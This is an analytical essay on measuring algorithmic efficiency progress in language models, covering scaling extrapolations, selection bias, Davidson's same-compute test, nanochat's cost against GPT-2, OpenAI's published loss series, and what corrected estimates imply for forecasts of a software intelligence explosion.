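The experiments could not have shown this, because Gundlach and colleagues trained every model on samples of the same web corpus. The gap is also the ratio of two uncertain numbers, one of which, the 6,930×, comes from extrapolating far beyond the measurements. The revision roughly doubled the gap, to 6.5×, without any experiment on datasets. Better tokenizers or many small inventions could also account for part of the gap.

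Both totals also measure efficiency by loss, which can miss much of the benefit of better data, as discussed in the section on data. So the small gap doesn't contradict Patel and Han's finding that better data brought large gains on benchmarks.

### Extrapolating across five orders of magnitude

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extends their line by about five orders of magnitude. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho calls this a heroic extrapolation and reports that the team had little compute.

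Small errors in the slopes change the total greatly over such a distance. In the revised version, the fitted exponents are 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. If the difference between them were 25% smaller, the total would fall from 3,360× to 485×, and if it were 25% larger, the total would rise to 35,860×, more than the whole gain that Ho and colleagues estimated.

The LSTM's exponent is less certain than the Transformer's. The Transformer's agrees with earlier work, but Gundlach and colleagues found very little research on scaling LSTMs, and they acknowledge that better settings at each size might have improved the LSTM's exponent. Settings clearly mattered, since turning off dropout, a technique that helps when training data is scarce, lowered one LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9.

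Other estimates at intermediate scales are roughly the same size. The extrapolated advantage of the Transformer at its introduction in 2017 is 91×, while Ho and colleagues' earlier work implies 60×. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) puts it at 10× to 50× at large scale, based on a literature review. Josephson's team also tested three other improvements on a 165-million-parameter model and found a combined gain of only 3.5×. So there is good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute, but not that it reached any particular value by 2023.

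Gundlach and colleagues probably underestimate the scale-dependent share because they gave mixtures of experts a constant gain of 2×. *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025), a study of scaling laws for mixtures of experts, finds that their advantage over ordinary models grows with compute. It predicts a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses 3.1% of its parameters for each token.

The measured rate of improvement depends even more on the choice of baseline. According to Gundlach and colleagues, a series of modern mixture-of-experts models trained with ever more compute improves by 63% a year relative to the LSTM. Relative to an ordinary Transformer, the same series improves by 0% a year, because they assume that its advantage over the Transformer is a constant multiplier. Both figures are valid, but a company would need the comparison with the Transformer to judge whether its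 current research is producing anything. LSTMs have also improved. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a modern variant reaches a lower training loss than Transformers for the same compute, so the shallow slope applies to the LSTMs of the 2010s but not to every later variant.

### Gains that shrink

Some gains shrink as models grow. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and Ma, 2025) compared ten optimizers, the procedures that adjust a model's parameters during training. The best group was 1.4 times as fast as the standard optimizer, AdamW, in models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast in models with 1.2 billion. An analyst who measured the gain on the small models and applied it to a large one would overestimate the contribution of research.

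Poor tuning may partly explain the fading. Researchers often find good settings on a small model and reuse them on a larger one, where those settings may no longer suit the optimizer. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) finds that the advantage of several of these optimizers shrinks quickly when researchers carry settings over in a common way, but holds up when they adjust the settings correctly for the model's width and depth.

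A design can become less efficient than the baseline as compute grows. In *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026), one architecture is about 1.34 times as efficient as an ordinary Transformer near 10²⁰ FLOP, but a variant in which only the middle of the model grows becomes less efficient than the Transformer at the largest budgets. A multiplier measured at a single scale can't reveal such changes, so analysts need to compare the two methods at two or more widely separated budgets, with both tuned at each.

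### Laboratories choose their own compute

These slopes all come from experiments in which researchers set each model's compute. Most estimates of the residual instead rely on models that companies chose to build, and the budget for each may depend on how good the company's methods are. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) explains how this dependence can bias those estimates.

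The 2024 equation by Ho and colleagues assumes that all developers have equally good methods in any given year. If developers with better methods also train on more data or with more compute, the regression attributes the effects of both the methods and the scale to compute, making the estimated slope too steep and the residual too small. The opposite errors occur if better methods go with smaller budgets.

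An invented example shows how sensitive the result is. Two companies train models in the same year, and one uses ten times as much compute as the other. An analyst estimates the slope from this pair alone, then applies it to a year with the familiar growth of 24× in effective compute and 4× in training compute, where the correct residual is 6×. If the methods of the company using more compute are 1.5 times as efficient, the estimated residual is about 3.7×. If the other company's methods are 1.5 times as efficient instead, the estimate is about 12×.

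Whitfill considers the direction hard to predict. Companies with the largest datasets may also have the best engineers and methods. But a company that can lead with a modest training run has less reason to pay for a huge one, while a competitor with worse methods has to make up for them with scale.

One piece of evidence suggests the published estimate is too high. The exponent on dataset size measures how quickly loss falls as a developer adds text. Controlled experiments give an exponent of about 0.37, but Ho and colleagues' regression gives about 0.04. The rate of progress is the yearly improvement divided by this exponent, so by Whitfill's first-pass calculation, Ho and colleagues overstated the rate about ninefold. The ninefold correction applies to the logarithmic rate, so 3× a year would become 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year.

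If selection caused the whole difference, the overstatement would be larger than ninefold, because the ninefold figure corrects only the exponent. Whitfill's equations show that the bias that lowers the exponent also raises the estimated yearly improvement. But selection is unlikely to be the only cause. Ho and colleagues attribute the difference to the scale of the models in their dataset, and Whitfill agrees that the two sets of results could differ for many reasons. It is therefore better to treat the ninefold figure as a reason for caution about the regression than to apply it as a correction.

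Whitfill also ran simulations that used the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 paper but set the simulated rate of progress at 45% a year. The regression estimated 16.5% a year when the correlation between dataset size and the hidden quality of methods was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. These results depend heavily on how much Whitfill assumed methods differ between developers.

More models of the same kind would not remove this bias. Whitfill suggests experiments that assign compute or methods at random, or data on an event that changed a company's compute without affecting its methods. A delayed chip delivery might qualify. Ho and colleagues reduce the problem in their 2025 estimate by taking the slope from within each Llama generation. They still assume that this slope applies to other developers' models, and they acknowledge that they have too little data on models across several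 orders of magnitude to test whether efficiency gains depend on scale.

### Training the new method at last year's compute

A company has the information to avoid both problems, because it can train any method at any budget it can afford. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes a test that separates a new method's gain from the effect of training it on more compute:

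1. Plot the performance of last year's method against training compute.
2. Train this year's method with last year's amount of compute.
3. Find the compute at which last year's method would have performed equally well.
4. Divide that figure by last year's compute.

The third step requires a curve, but a company will have measured only some points on it. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) compares optimizers by training the baseline at a series of budgets, joining the results with straight lines, and extending the outermost segments if the new result lies outside the range.

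In Davidson's hypothetical example, a company trained its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The usual comparison uses the finished 2026 model, while the test uses a smaller version of it.

| Comparison | Compute used with 2026 method | Compute needed with 2025 method | Efficiency gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished 2026 model | 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | about 3× |
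| 2026 method at 2025 compute | 10²⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ | 2.5× |

The two calculations divide the same tenfold growth in effective compute differently, from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP on the 2025 curve. The usual calculation attributes 3× to compute and 3.3× to algorithms. The test attributes 4× to compute and 2.5× to algorithms, because tripling compute raises effective compute more with the 2026 method than with the 2025 one.

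The test also relies less on extrapolation. The company never trained its 2025 method above 10²⁵ FLOP, so the usual comparison extends the old curve tenfold, while the test extends it only 2.5-fold. But settings chosen for the large run may not suit the small one, which would make the new method look worse than it is. A method like QK-norm, whose main benefit is to keep very large runs stable, might show no gain in the test.

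Davidson suspects that rumours of 10× yearly efficiency gains at AI companies come from the usual comparison, but concludes that the distortion is probably small because companies are likely to repeat the comparison every few months. Compute grows little in that time, and each comparison uses a recent method as its baseline. In the example, a single yearly comparison overstates the gain by a factor of 1.33. If compute and the slope both rose steadily and the company measured every quarter, the four errors would compound to a factor of only about 1.07.

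This conclusion rests on a guess about what companies do, and Davidson asks them to publish the data. It also doesn't apply to outside estimates that compare today's models with a baseline from many years ago. Gundlach and colleagues' comparison with the LSTM is an extreme case, since its estimate of algorithmic progress includes the effects of more than a decade of growth in compute. Davidson is interested in the question because of forecasts of automated AI research, in which training compute might stay almost fixed.

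### Telling the three problems apart

An analyst with a suspiciously large residual can look for the following patterns.

| Pattern in the data | Likely problem | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The gain persists at last year's compute, but shrinks when the new method uses last year's data or tasks | Missing input | Measure the growth of that input and subtract its effect |
| With the same data, the gain over a fixed baseline keeps growing as compute rises | Wrong slope | Use the gain at last year's compute, and update the baseline often |
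| The slope within one developer's model family differs from the slope across developers in the same year | Selection | Use slopes from controlled runs |

The patterns can occur together. A better corpus can steepen the curve, as Ardalani and colleagues found, so a gain that grows with scale doesn't rule out a missing data input. Davidson's test can't rule one out either, because this year's method normally comes with this year's data. The analyst has to repeat the test with the old data to separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

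Periods when training compute barely grows are especially informative, because the false part of the residual is proportional to compute growth. Ho notes in the Epoch AI essay that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than scale-dependent methods do. This reasoning assumes the compute figures are complete, since uncounted reinforcement learning could make total compute look flat when it was rising.

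## Two accounts worked through from start to finish

An analyst can apply all of these corrections to two recent cases. In the first, a programmer published the code, cost and running time of a small model. In the second, OpenAI published the loss of 13 large models but almost nothing about what went into them.

### Matching GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPU v3 chips for 168 hours, which cost about $43,000 at the time. In January 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, matched GPT-2's score on CORE, which combines 22 tests of reasoning and knowledge, for about $73. *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) describes how he used nanochat, an open-source program for training small chatbots, and ran eight H100 chips for 3.04 hours at about $24 an hour for all eight. The cost had fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years, or 2.5× a year.

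In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes guesses how the 600× might divide. Cheaper hardware gets 6×, better learning algorithms 5×, optimization of the code for particular hardware 2.5×, and better data 8×. Removing hardware, optimization and data in turn gives these rates:

| Stage of the account | Factor remaining | Rate per year | Time for cost to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any correction | 600× | 2.5× | 9 months |
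| Without cheaper hardware (6×) | 100× | 1.9× | 13 months |
| Also without optimization (2.5×) | 40× | 1.7× | 16 months |
| Also without better data (8×) | 5× | 1.26× | 36 months |

None of the four factors was measured from these two training runs. Byrnes got the 6× by compounding Epoch AI's general trend of 30% more FLOP per dollar each year, so it doesn't reflect the prices of the two chips. The other three are guesses Byrnes offered as a quick plausibility check. The four factors multiply to exactly 600, presumably because Byrnes chose them to, so checking the product can't reveal a mistake. Byrnes also notes that newer chips suit language models better in ways their peak speed may not show. If that made hardware 10× cheaper for this purpose instead of 6×, only 60× would remain for everything else, or 1.8× a year.

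A forecaster who wants to know how much capability a fixed budget will buy needs the 2.5× figure. For research productivity, the last row probably removes too much, because much of the data gain comes from better selection of web pages, which counts as productivity by the criterion given earlier. The estimate is 1.7× a year if the whole data gain is kept, while the 1.26× covers only learning algorithms, such as architectures and optimizers.

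### Comparing the guesses with measurements

Patel and Han's experiment is a good check because it covers nearly the same period at a similar scale. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ FLOP, and a nanochat model as good as GPT-2 takes roughly 4 × 10¹⁹. They also started from OpenWebText, which closely resembles GPT-2's training data. They measured a gain of 12.0× for data alone, or about 7.0× if its overlap with recipes is split evenly, so the guess of 8× is reasonable. The guess of 5× for algorithms looks high next to their 3.7×, or 2.15× after the same split.

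The two guesses look worse in combination, because they multiply to 40× and the measured joint gain was only about 15×. Improvements that the experiment didn't cover could explain some of the remaining factor of 2.7. Patel and Han used one tokenizer throughout, whereas Byrnes cites a comparison in which nanochat's tokenizer compressed text up to 15% better than GPT-2's. Karpathy also used the Muon optimizer. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* credits Muon with a gain of about 2×, but Wen and colleagues found at most 1.4× for the best optimizers in their controlled comparison.

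Alternatively, Byrnes may have underestimated the gain from optimization, but this seems unlikely. If hardware contributed 6× and data and recipes together contributed 15×, optimization would have to contribute 6.7× instead of 2.5×. At their full 16-bit speed, eight H100s would perform about 8.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 3.04 hours, so nanochat's utilization was about 46%. If optimization consisted only of better utilization, GPT-2's utilization would have been 18% with a 2.5× gain and 7% with a 6.7× gain. Megatron-LM's results from the same year imply about 22% on 512 chips. One commenter on Byrnes's essay also notes that TPUs get closer to their peak than GPUs do on plain matrix multiplication, although OpenAI's early software may still have been very inefficient.

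In March 2026, nanochat contributors switched their training data from FineWeb-Edu to ClimbMix, an Nvidia dataset, and the time needed to beat GPT-2 fell from 2.76 hours to 2.02, a 1.37× speedup. This probably overstates the benefit a little. The earlier model scored 0.2602 against a target of 0.2565, while the new one scored 0.2571, so the earlier run could have stopped sooner and still passed. At $24 an hour, the 2.02-hour run costs about $48, nearly 900 times less than training GPT-2 did.

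The yearly rate also depends on how much tuning the cheaper model has received. When Karpathy released *nanochat* (2025) in October, it took about 12 hours and $290 to slightly outperform GPT-2. That was 150 times cheaper than the original, which means the cost had fallen by 2.1× a year. Less than four months later, after the project had adopted many improvements from the NanoGPT speedrun, the factor reached 600×. The same calculation done in October would have shown noticeably slower progress over almost the same seven years.

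### Costs outside the $73

The $73 covers one successful run on rented chips and excludes the cost of building the dataset. Suppose a dataset like FineWeb-Edu cost $50,000 to make. If Karpathy had needed to pay for it alone, nanochat would have cost more than GPT-2's training run. If 1,000 users split the cost, each model would cost $50 more, or $123 in total. The cost would then have fallen 350× from GPT-2's $43,000, or 2.3× a year. The $43,000 also excludes the cost of GPT-2's dataset, so a complete comparison would add something to both sides.

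The experiments that produced the improvements and the labour behind them are also missing. METR valued the labour in the NanoGPT speedrun alone at about $250,000. By the earlier test, these costs belong in the account of research.

A reader of Karpathy's write-up asked for the data mixture, the effective number of training tokens and curves of loss against compute, to make the comparison with GPT-2 more rigorous. A more direct test would be to train the 2019 recipe on the new data, and the new recipe on the 2019 data, until each matched GPT-2's score. If Byrnes's factors are right, the first run would cost about $365 (5 × $73) and the second about $584 (8 × $73). It would therefore be cheap to measure the factors at this scale instead of guessing them, if the old recipe can reach the target without much retuning.

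### OpenAI's loss series

Nobody outside OpenAI can run such a test on its models. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki published the losses of 13 of these models, starting with GPT-3.5, on a fixed sample of OpenAI code that had been kept out of training. The losses are given as log-perplexity, which Raschka (2026) defines in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* as the average negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token that came next.

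*OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These losses correspond to geometric mean probabilities of 37%, 40% and 47% for the correct next token.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two lines to the series. The lines meet in February 2026, when the yearly fall in loss increased sevenfold, from 0.022 to 0.156. They left an unreleased OpenAI model out of the fit, so that model did not cause the bend.

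The earlier line combines a steep drop with a long plateau. Loss fell by 0.08 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, about as much as the line falls from 2022 through 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 was little better by this measure than GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, and that improvement resumed with GPT-5.3. The sevenfold acceleration therefore partly reflects how slow the preceding years were. Between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and November 2026, by which time OpenAI had reached a loss of 0.76, loss fell by an average of about 0.04 a year, a little under twice the earlier line's rate.

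A change of tokenizer may have exaggerated the plateau. OpenAI adopted a new tokenizer with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published losses don't correct for this. If a tokenizer splits the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict. With 5% fewer tokens, a model that predicted the code as well as GPT-4 would have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. That difference is large enough to hide more than two years of progress at the earlier rate. Loss per byte of text, which nanochat's contributors report, avoids this problem.

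But a tokenizer change in 2024 can't explain a bend in 2026. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but adds that OpenAI admits its held-out sample is small.

### What could have made loss fall faster

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, argues that the bend reflects delayed progress. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years while its researchers kept improving their methods. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. With the pretraining problems solved, gw suggests, OpenAI could apply all of that research together and use its accumulated chips for several increasingly large runs over the next five or six months. gw isn't certain of this, but considers it the explanation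 that others have to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out.

If gw is right, the loss curve shows when OpenAI used its research, but is weak evidence of how fast the researchers were working in 2026. As in the earlier example of a company that spends a year building training tasks, averaging over the plateau and the fall would give a better estimate of productivity than the slope since February.

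There is independent reason to expect that compute rose. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that competition left OpenAI little time to prepare GPT-5. Extending post-training takes high-quality data, which is slow to design and collect, and many experiments, which need more time and compute on a larger model. OpenAI therefore concentrated on a smaller model. Epoch AI expected this departure from the usual growth in compute to be temporary.

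The table goes through the possible causes using public information.

| Possible cause | Evidence | Does public information rule it in or out? |
|---|---|---|
| More pretraining compute | Epoch AI's forecast for GPT-6 and gw's account of larger runs; no FLOP figures | In, but its size is unknown |
| Better chip utilization | No figures from OpenAI, but utilization has a ceiling | Out as the main cause |
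| Better or more suitable data | Nothing on the amount, sources or share of code | Silent |
| Teacher models and synthetic text | Nothing on their use in pretraining | Silent |
| Human feedback and RL tasks | Developers normally add these after the stage that the loss measures | Out, unless OpenAI also used such material in pretraining |
| Better training methods | Brockman's description of two years of research | In, but its size is unknown |

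Data is the most serious gap because, as described earlier, training on more code would lower the loss on this test in particular. Raschka thinks some future gains may come from unglamorous decisions such as how much code to include. The loss could also fall if OpenAI's models wrote part of the held-out code, because later models trained on similar output would predict it more easily.

Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training FLOP. A rough calculation shows how much that would help. Assume, as in the earlier example about number formats, that a tenfold increase in compute reduces loss by 11%. Starting from a loss of 0.90, a fall of 0.022 in a year then corresponds to a 1.6-fold increase in effective compute, and a fall of 0.156 to a 43-fold increase. For the larger fall, the residual would be about 11× if OpenAI's pretraining compute grew 4× over that year, but only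 2.2× if it grew 20×.

The assumed slope matters just as much. If a tenfold increase in compute reduced loss by 15%, the 43× would shrink to 15×, and a company that had increased its compute 15-fold would have needed no improvement in methods or data. To estimate a residual from this series, an analyst needs the compute for each model and a slope from controlled runs. Measuring loss on text other than code and training a model with the old recipe on the new data would help separate the effects of data and methods.

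Data from more companies would also show whether the bend is specific to OpenAI. Mowshowitz quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as hoping that other companies would publish their figures, and Kaplan released Anthropic's curve soon afterwards. Kaplan said separately that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used under 10²⁶ FLOP. This gives an upper limit on those models' compute, but calculating a growth rate requires a figure for each model.

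### Progress that loss does not measure

A loss series doesn't measure what post-training adds. Pachocki points out that reasoning at length before answering doesn't reduce a model's loss. By this measure, OpenAI made almost no progress during the period when reasoning models greatly improved its results.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a LessWrong thread that its author still updates, reports that the rate of improvement among leading models on the Epoch Capabilities Index roughly doubled in mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models appeared, and that the acceleration came from OpenAI. Anthropic's rate roughly doubled about a year later. Many people attribute this second change to AI agents that help with research, but nostalgebraist asks whether Anthropic just scaled up RL for reasoning later than OpenAI did. An analyst looking only at pretraining loss would have missed OpenAI's acceleration.

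The reverse happened in 2026, when loss broke from its trend but the Epoch Capabilities Index and another capability measure, MCI, did not, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR researchers suggested on 5 December that this could be because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that received less review than its usual reports.

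An estimate from open models suggests how much progress a loss series could miss. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* compares reasoning models whose base models had the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose 52% as fast as those of the best open models, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%. The result was similar for perplexity measured on code, web text or a mixture of pretraining data.

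In the example used throughout, effective compute grows 24× a year. If Ivanov's figure applied, progress at fixed perplexity would account for 24^0.52, or about 5.2×, of that growth, and loss would reflect only the remaining 4.6×. If training compute grew 4×, an analyst using loss would report a residual of 1.15× a year instead of 6×. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to the leading closed models, and some of the progress at fixed perplexity may come from more RL compute. Even so, a correction derived from loss can be badly wrong when applied to a residual based on benchmarks.

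### Removing data from the three published estimates

Data is also the largest uncertainty in the three published residuals. The table shows what remains of each residual for three possible values of s, the share of the residual's logarithm that is due to data. A residual R becomes R^(1 − s). The figures in brackets are efficiency doubling times.

| Starting residual, per year | Data share 0% | Data share 40% | Data share 72% |
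|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3× (7.6 months) | 1.93× (12.6 months) | 1.36× (27 months) |
| 6× | 6× (4.6 months) | 2.93× (7.7 months) | 1.65× (16.6 months) |
| 10× | 10× (3.6 months) | 3.98× (6.0 months) | 1.91× (12.9 months) |

All three shares are assumptions. The 72% is the average division of Patel and Han's joint gain, and it comes from small models. The 40% is a middle value not based on any measurement. Byrnes's guesses for nanochat would imply 56% of the combined gain from data and algorithms, but nanochat is also a small model.

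The choice of share matters about as much as the choice of estimate. A 40% share lowers the 6× estimate to almost exactly the older estimate of 3×. A 72% share lowers even the 10× estimate to below 2×, although the resulting doubling time of 12.9 months is still rapid progress.

The rows don't all need the same correction. A high data share fits the benchmark-based 6× better than the loss-based 3×, for the reasons given earlier. The 10× is meant to include post-training, where commissioned tasks could make the data share higher or lower than in pretraining.

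The table also removes all data improvements, including better filtering methods. An analyst who counts those methods as research productivity should use a smaller share, but no public experiment has measured it.

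## Using the corrected figure in forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasters want the residual mainly to estimate what would happen if AI systems took over AI research. Better methods would let a company run more automated researchers on the same chips, and those researchers would then look for still better methods. If this loop keeps speeding up without more chips or human staff, forecasters call it a software intelligence explosion. METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) asks whether the rapid growth in AI capabilities over the past five years will accelerate.

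In the simplest models, the forecast depends on one ratio, r, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs. An error in the residual therefore directly affects r.

### Why the threshold is 1

The usual model, which economists first used for whole economies, relates progress to research effort:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = \delta\,R^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

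A is efficiency, R is research input and δ is a constant. λ is below 1 if people working at the same time duplicate one another's work, and β is larger if ideas quickly become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, $g_A = \delta R^{\lambda}A^{-\beta}$. If that rate has been steady while research input grew at a rate $g_R$, the extra effort must have just offset the growing difficulty, so $\lambda g_R = \beta g_A$ and

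$$r = \frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

Both rates are in natural logarithms per year. When cumulative research input doubles, efficiency rises by a factor of $2^r$.

Once AIs do all the research using a fixed stock of chips, R grows in proportion to A, and the growth rate of efficiency becomes proportional to $A^{\lambda-\beta}$. That rate rises if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. For example, suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling of efficiency takes six months. With an r of 1.25, the next two doublings take 5.2 and 4.5 months. With an r of 0.8, they take 7.1 and 8.5 months, and later doublings keep getting slower.

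### Correcting the numerator or the denominator

In the example used throughout, the measured residual is 6× a year and expert hours, an uncounted input, grow 3×. Suppose research staff grow about 2.4× a year, a natural log of 0.86. The uncorrected r is then ln 6 ÷ 0.86, or 2.08.

| Weight of expert hours relative to compute | Corrected residual | r |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 6× | 2.08 |
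| 0.25 | 4.6× | 1.76 |
| 0.5 | 3.5× | 1.44 |
| 1 | 2× | 0.81 |

Including the omitted input raises r in every corrected case, but it changes the forecast from fizzling to accelerating only if the input's weight is above about 0.85.

This calculation corrects the numerator, which makes sense for expert work that goes into the models themselves, such as training tasks. If the experts instead write test questions that researchers use to compare methods, their hours belong in the denominator with staff and experiments. If those hours account for a third of research input, the denominator becomes ⅔ × 0.86 + ⅓ × ln 3, or 0.94, and r falls to 1.91.

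Applying both corrections to the same hours would give 1.32, which is too low because it removes the experts' contribution twice. To correct both parts of the ratio, an analyst has to divide the hours between them first.

The denominator correction is small because expert hours grew only a little faster than staff. But if AIs can replace the staff and not the experts, only two-thirds of the research input can grow along with efficiency. In that case, if the inputs combine as in Greenblatt's formula, with each raised to a fixed power, the figure to compare with 1 is ⅔ × 1.91, or 1.27.

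### Published estimates

Most estimates of the denominator start from laboratory staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects figures showing that OpenAI's headcount has grown about 2.3× a year since late 2022, and headcount across AI laboratories about 2.4×. Research and engineering staff across the whole sector have grown by about 23% a year. A broader count is defensible because laboratories use ideas from outside, but it would raise r about fourfold.

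Tadepalli's October paper takes the numerator from four estimates of how fast the compute needed for a fixed task falls. It gives half the weight to an estimate based on the prices developers charge for running open models, because the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on the compute needed to run a model, not to train it.

| Estimate | Growth of efficiency, log points a year | Weight |
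|---|---|---|
| Price of running open models, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 1.17 | 1/2 |
| Pretraining compute, from the 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues | 0.99 | 1/6 |
| Image recognition | 0.92 | 1/6 |
| Gains that don't depend on scale, from Gundlach and colleagues | 0.09 | 1/6 |

The weighted average is 0.92. Dividing it by staff growth of 0.86 gives an r of 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. Leaving out the much lower last estimate would raise r to about 1.26.

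In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AIs to keep taking over more kinds of research task, because the tasks that only humans can do would otherwise limit progress. The ratio for this condition is 3.45, but its interval also extends below 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of simulations. Tadepalli warns against reading this as a probability, because the simulations draw their inputs from ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together.

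An omitted input also affects that rate. The price-based and pretraining estimates, which carry two-thirds of the weight, can both include gains from better data. If a fifth of the growth in each came from data that companies bought, the pooled rate would fall to 0.77 and r to 0.89. This would move the central forecast from slight acceleration to slight deceleration, although both values are well inside the interval.

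Prices can also hide increases in training compute, another uncounted input. Developers can make a model cheaper to run by distilling it from a larger one or training a small model for longer. Tadepalli cites an estimate that a tenfold saving in running a model takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Adjusting for cheaper chips doesn't remove this effect, and developers couldn't keep trading more training compute for lower running costs if their total compute were fixed.

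### When experiments need more chips

Staff are also only part of the research input. In November 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill included the compute used for experiments in a calculation for Epoch AI. OpenAI's compute spending was growing about 3.7× a year, or 1.3 in natural logarithms, and its staff was growing by 0.85 in the same units. They weighted compute by its share of research spending, about two-thirds, making the same assumption about competitive markets that Solow used. Research input then grows by 1.15 a year. With efficiency growing 3× a year, or 1.1, r is about 0.96.

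Automation has the larger effect, because AIs can multiply the labour while the chips for experiments stay fixed. If labour has a weight of one-third, doubling it multiplies research input by only 2^(1/3), or about 1.26. The figure to compare with 1 is therefore r/3.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r from the number of research papers, getting 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. Dividing these central estimates by three gives 0.63 and 0.42, both below 1. The upper end of the language-model range, 3.21, would still give 1.07. Greenblatt's formula, which gives labour a weight of 0.55, would reduce the central language-model estimate only to 1.04.

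These weights assume that labour can partly replace compute, and the evidence on this is contradictory. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) compares the ratio of research compute to staff with the ratio of wages to compute prices at four AI laboratories from 2014 to 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to labour, the laboratories used much more of it per person. This gives an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, meaning that the two replace each other easily, and in that case r needs no reduction.

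A useful experiment may have to be nearly as large as a frontier training run. The price of such an experiment has risen faster than wages, and when Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. An intelligence explosion would then require ideas to become easier to find as research advances, which they consider fairly implausible.

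Both results use only 27 observations and depend on a poorly measured input, research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for it, so they used a report about OpenAI in 2024 to assume it was a third of training compute at every laboratory in every year. In the second version, this amounts to assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments each laboratory could run never changed. They acknowledge that this could make the second result badly wrong.

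### Faster progress that depends on growing compute

In the February 2026 essay for Epoch AI, Ho describes two further corrections that work in opposite directions. Many estimates of r assume that efficiency grows 3× a year, while Ho's best guess is 10×. With staff growth of 0.86, using 10× would raise r from 1.28 to 2.68. But Ho isn't sure that progress was this fast before the recent growth of post-training, and the numerator (efficiency growth) and denominator (staff growth) should cover the same years.

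A correction in the opposite direction removes gains that appeared only because companies trained ever larger models. Existing estimates of r count these gains as results of research, but the gains would stop if training compute stayed fixed. Davidson thinks progress might then be half as fast, which would halve r. Davidson's same-compute test would measure the effect directly.

| Numerator | Growth of efficiency, log points a year | r |
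|---|---|---|
| 3× a year | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 10× a year | 2.30 | 2.68 |
| 10× a year, halved because compute is fixed | 1.15 | 1.34 |
| The same, with 40% of the remainder due to data AIs can't supply | 0.69 | 0.80 |

The halving and the 40% are assumptions, and so is the lack of overlap between them in the last row. If a better corpus helps large models more, an analyst could remove the same gain twice, once as data and again as a benefit of scale.

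Ho thinks compute bottlenecks will probably prevent an explosion, but puts the chance of efficiency improving 100,000-fold in a year at about 15%. The bottlenecks might not prevent one because gains from data may depend less on scale than gains from model design do. Ho suggests that better RL environments alone might even be enough for an explosion, if AIs could build them.

### Whether AI could supply the missing data

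An input that limits human researchers won't necessarily limit automated ones. If AIs can produce both the data and the methods, the analyst shouldn't subtract the data's whole contribution from r, because the supply of data would grow with the AI workforce. Producing the data would still use compute, though, and in these forecasts the same fixed stock of chips also has to run the AI researchers and their experiments.

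Greenblatt credits better RL environments more to know-how and AI labour than to extra experts, and he thinks AIs could do most of this work. In a debate with Dwarkesh Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ryan Greenblatt*, 2026), he predicted that removing the last two doublings of expert-written data would make little difference. He also guessed that companies spend 10 to 20 times as much on compute as on data.

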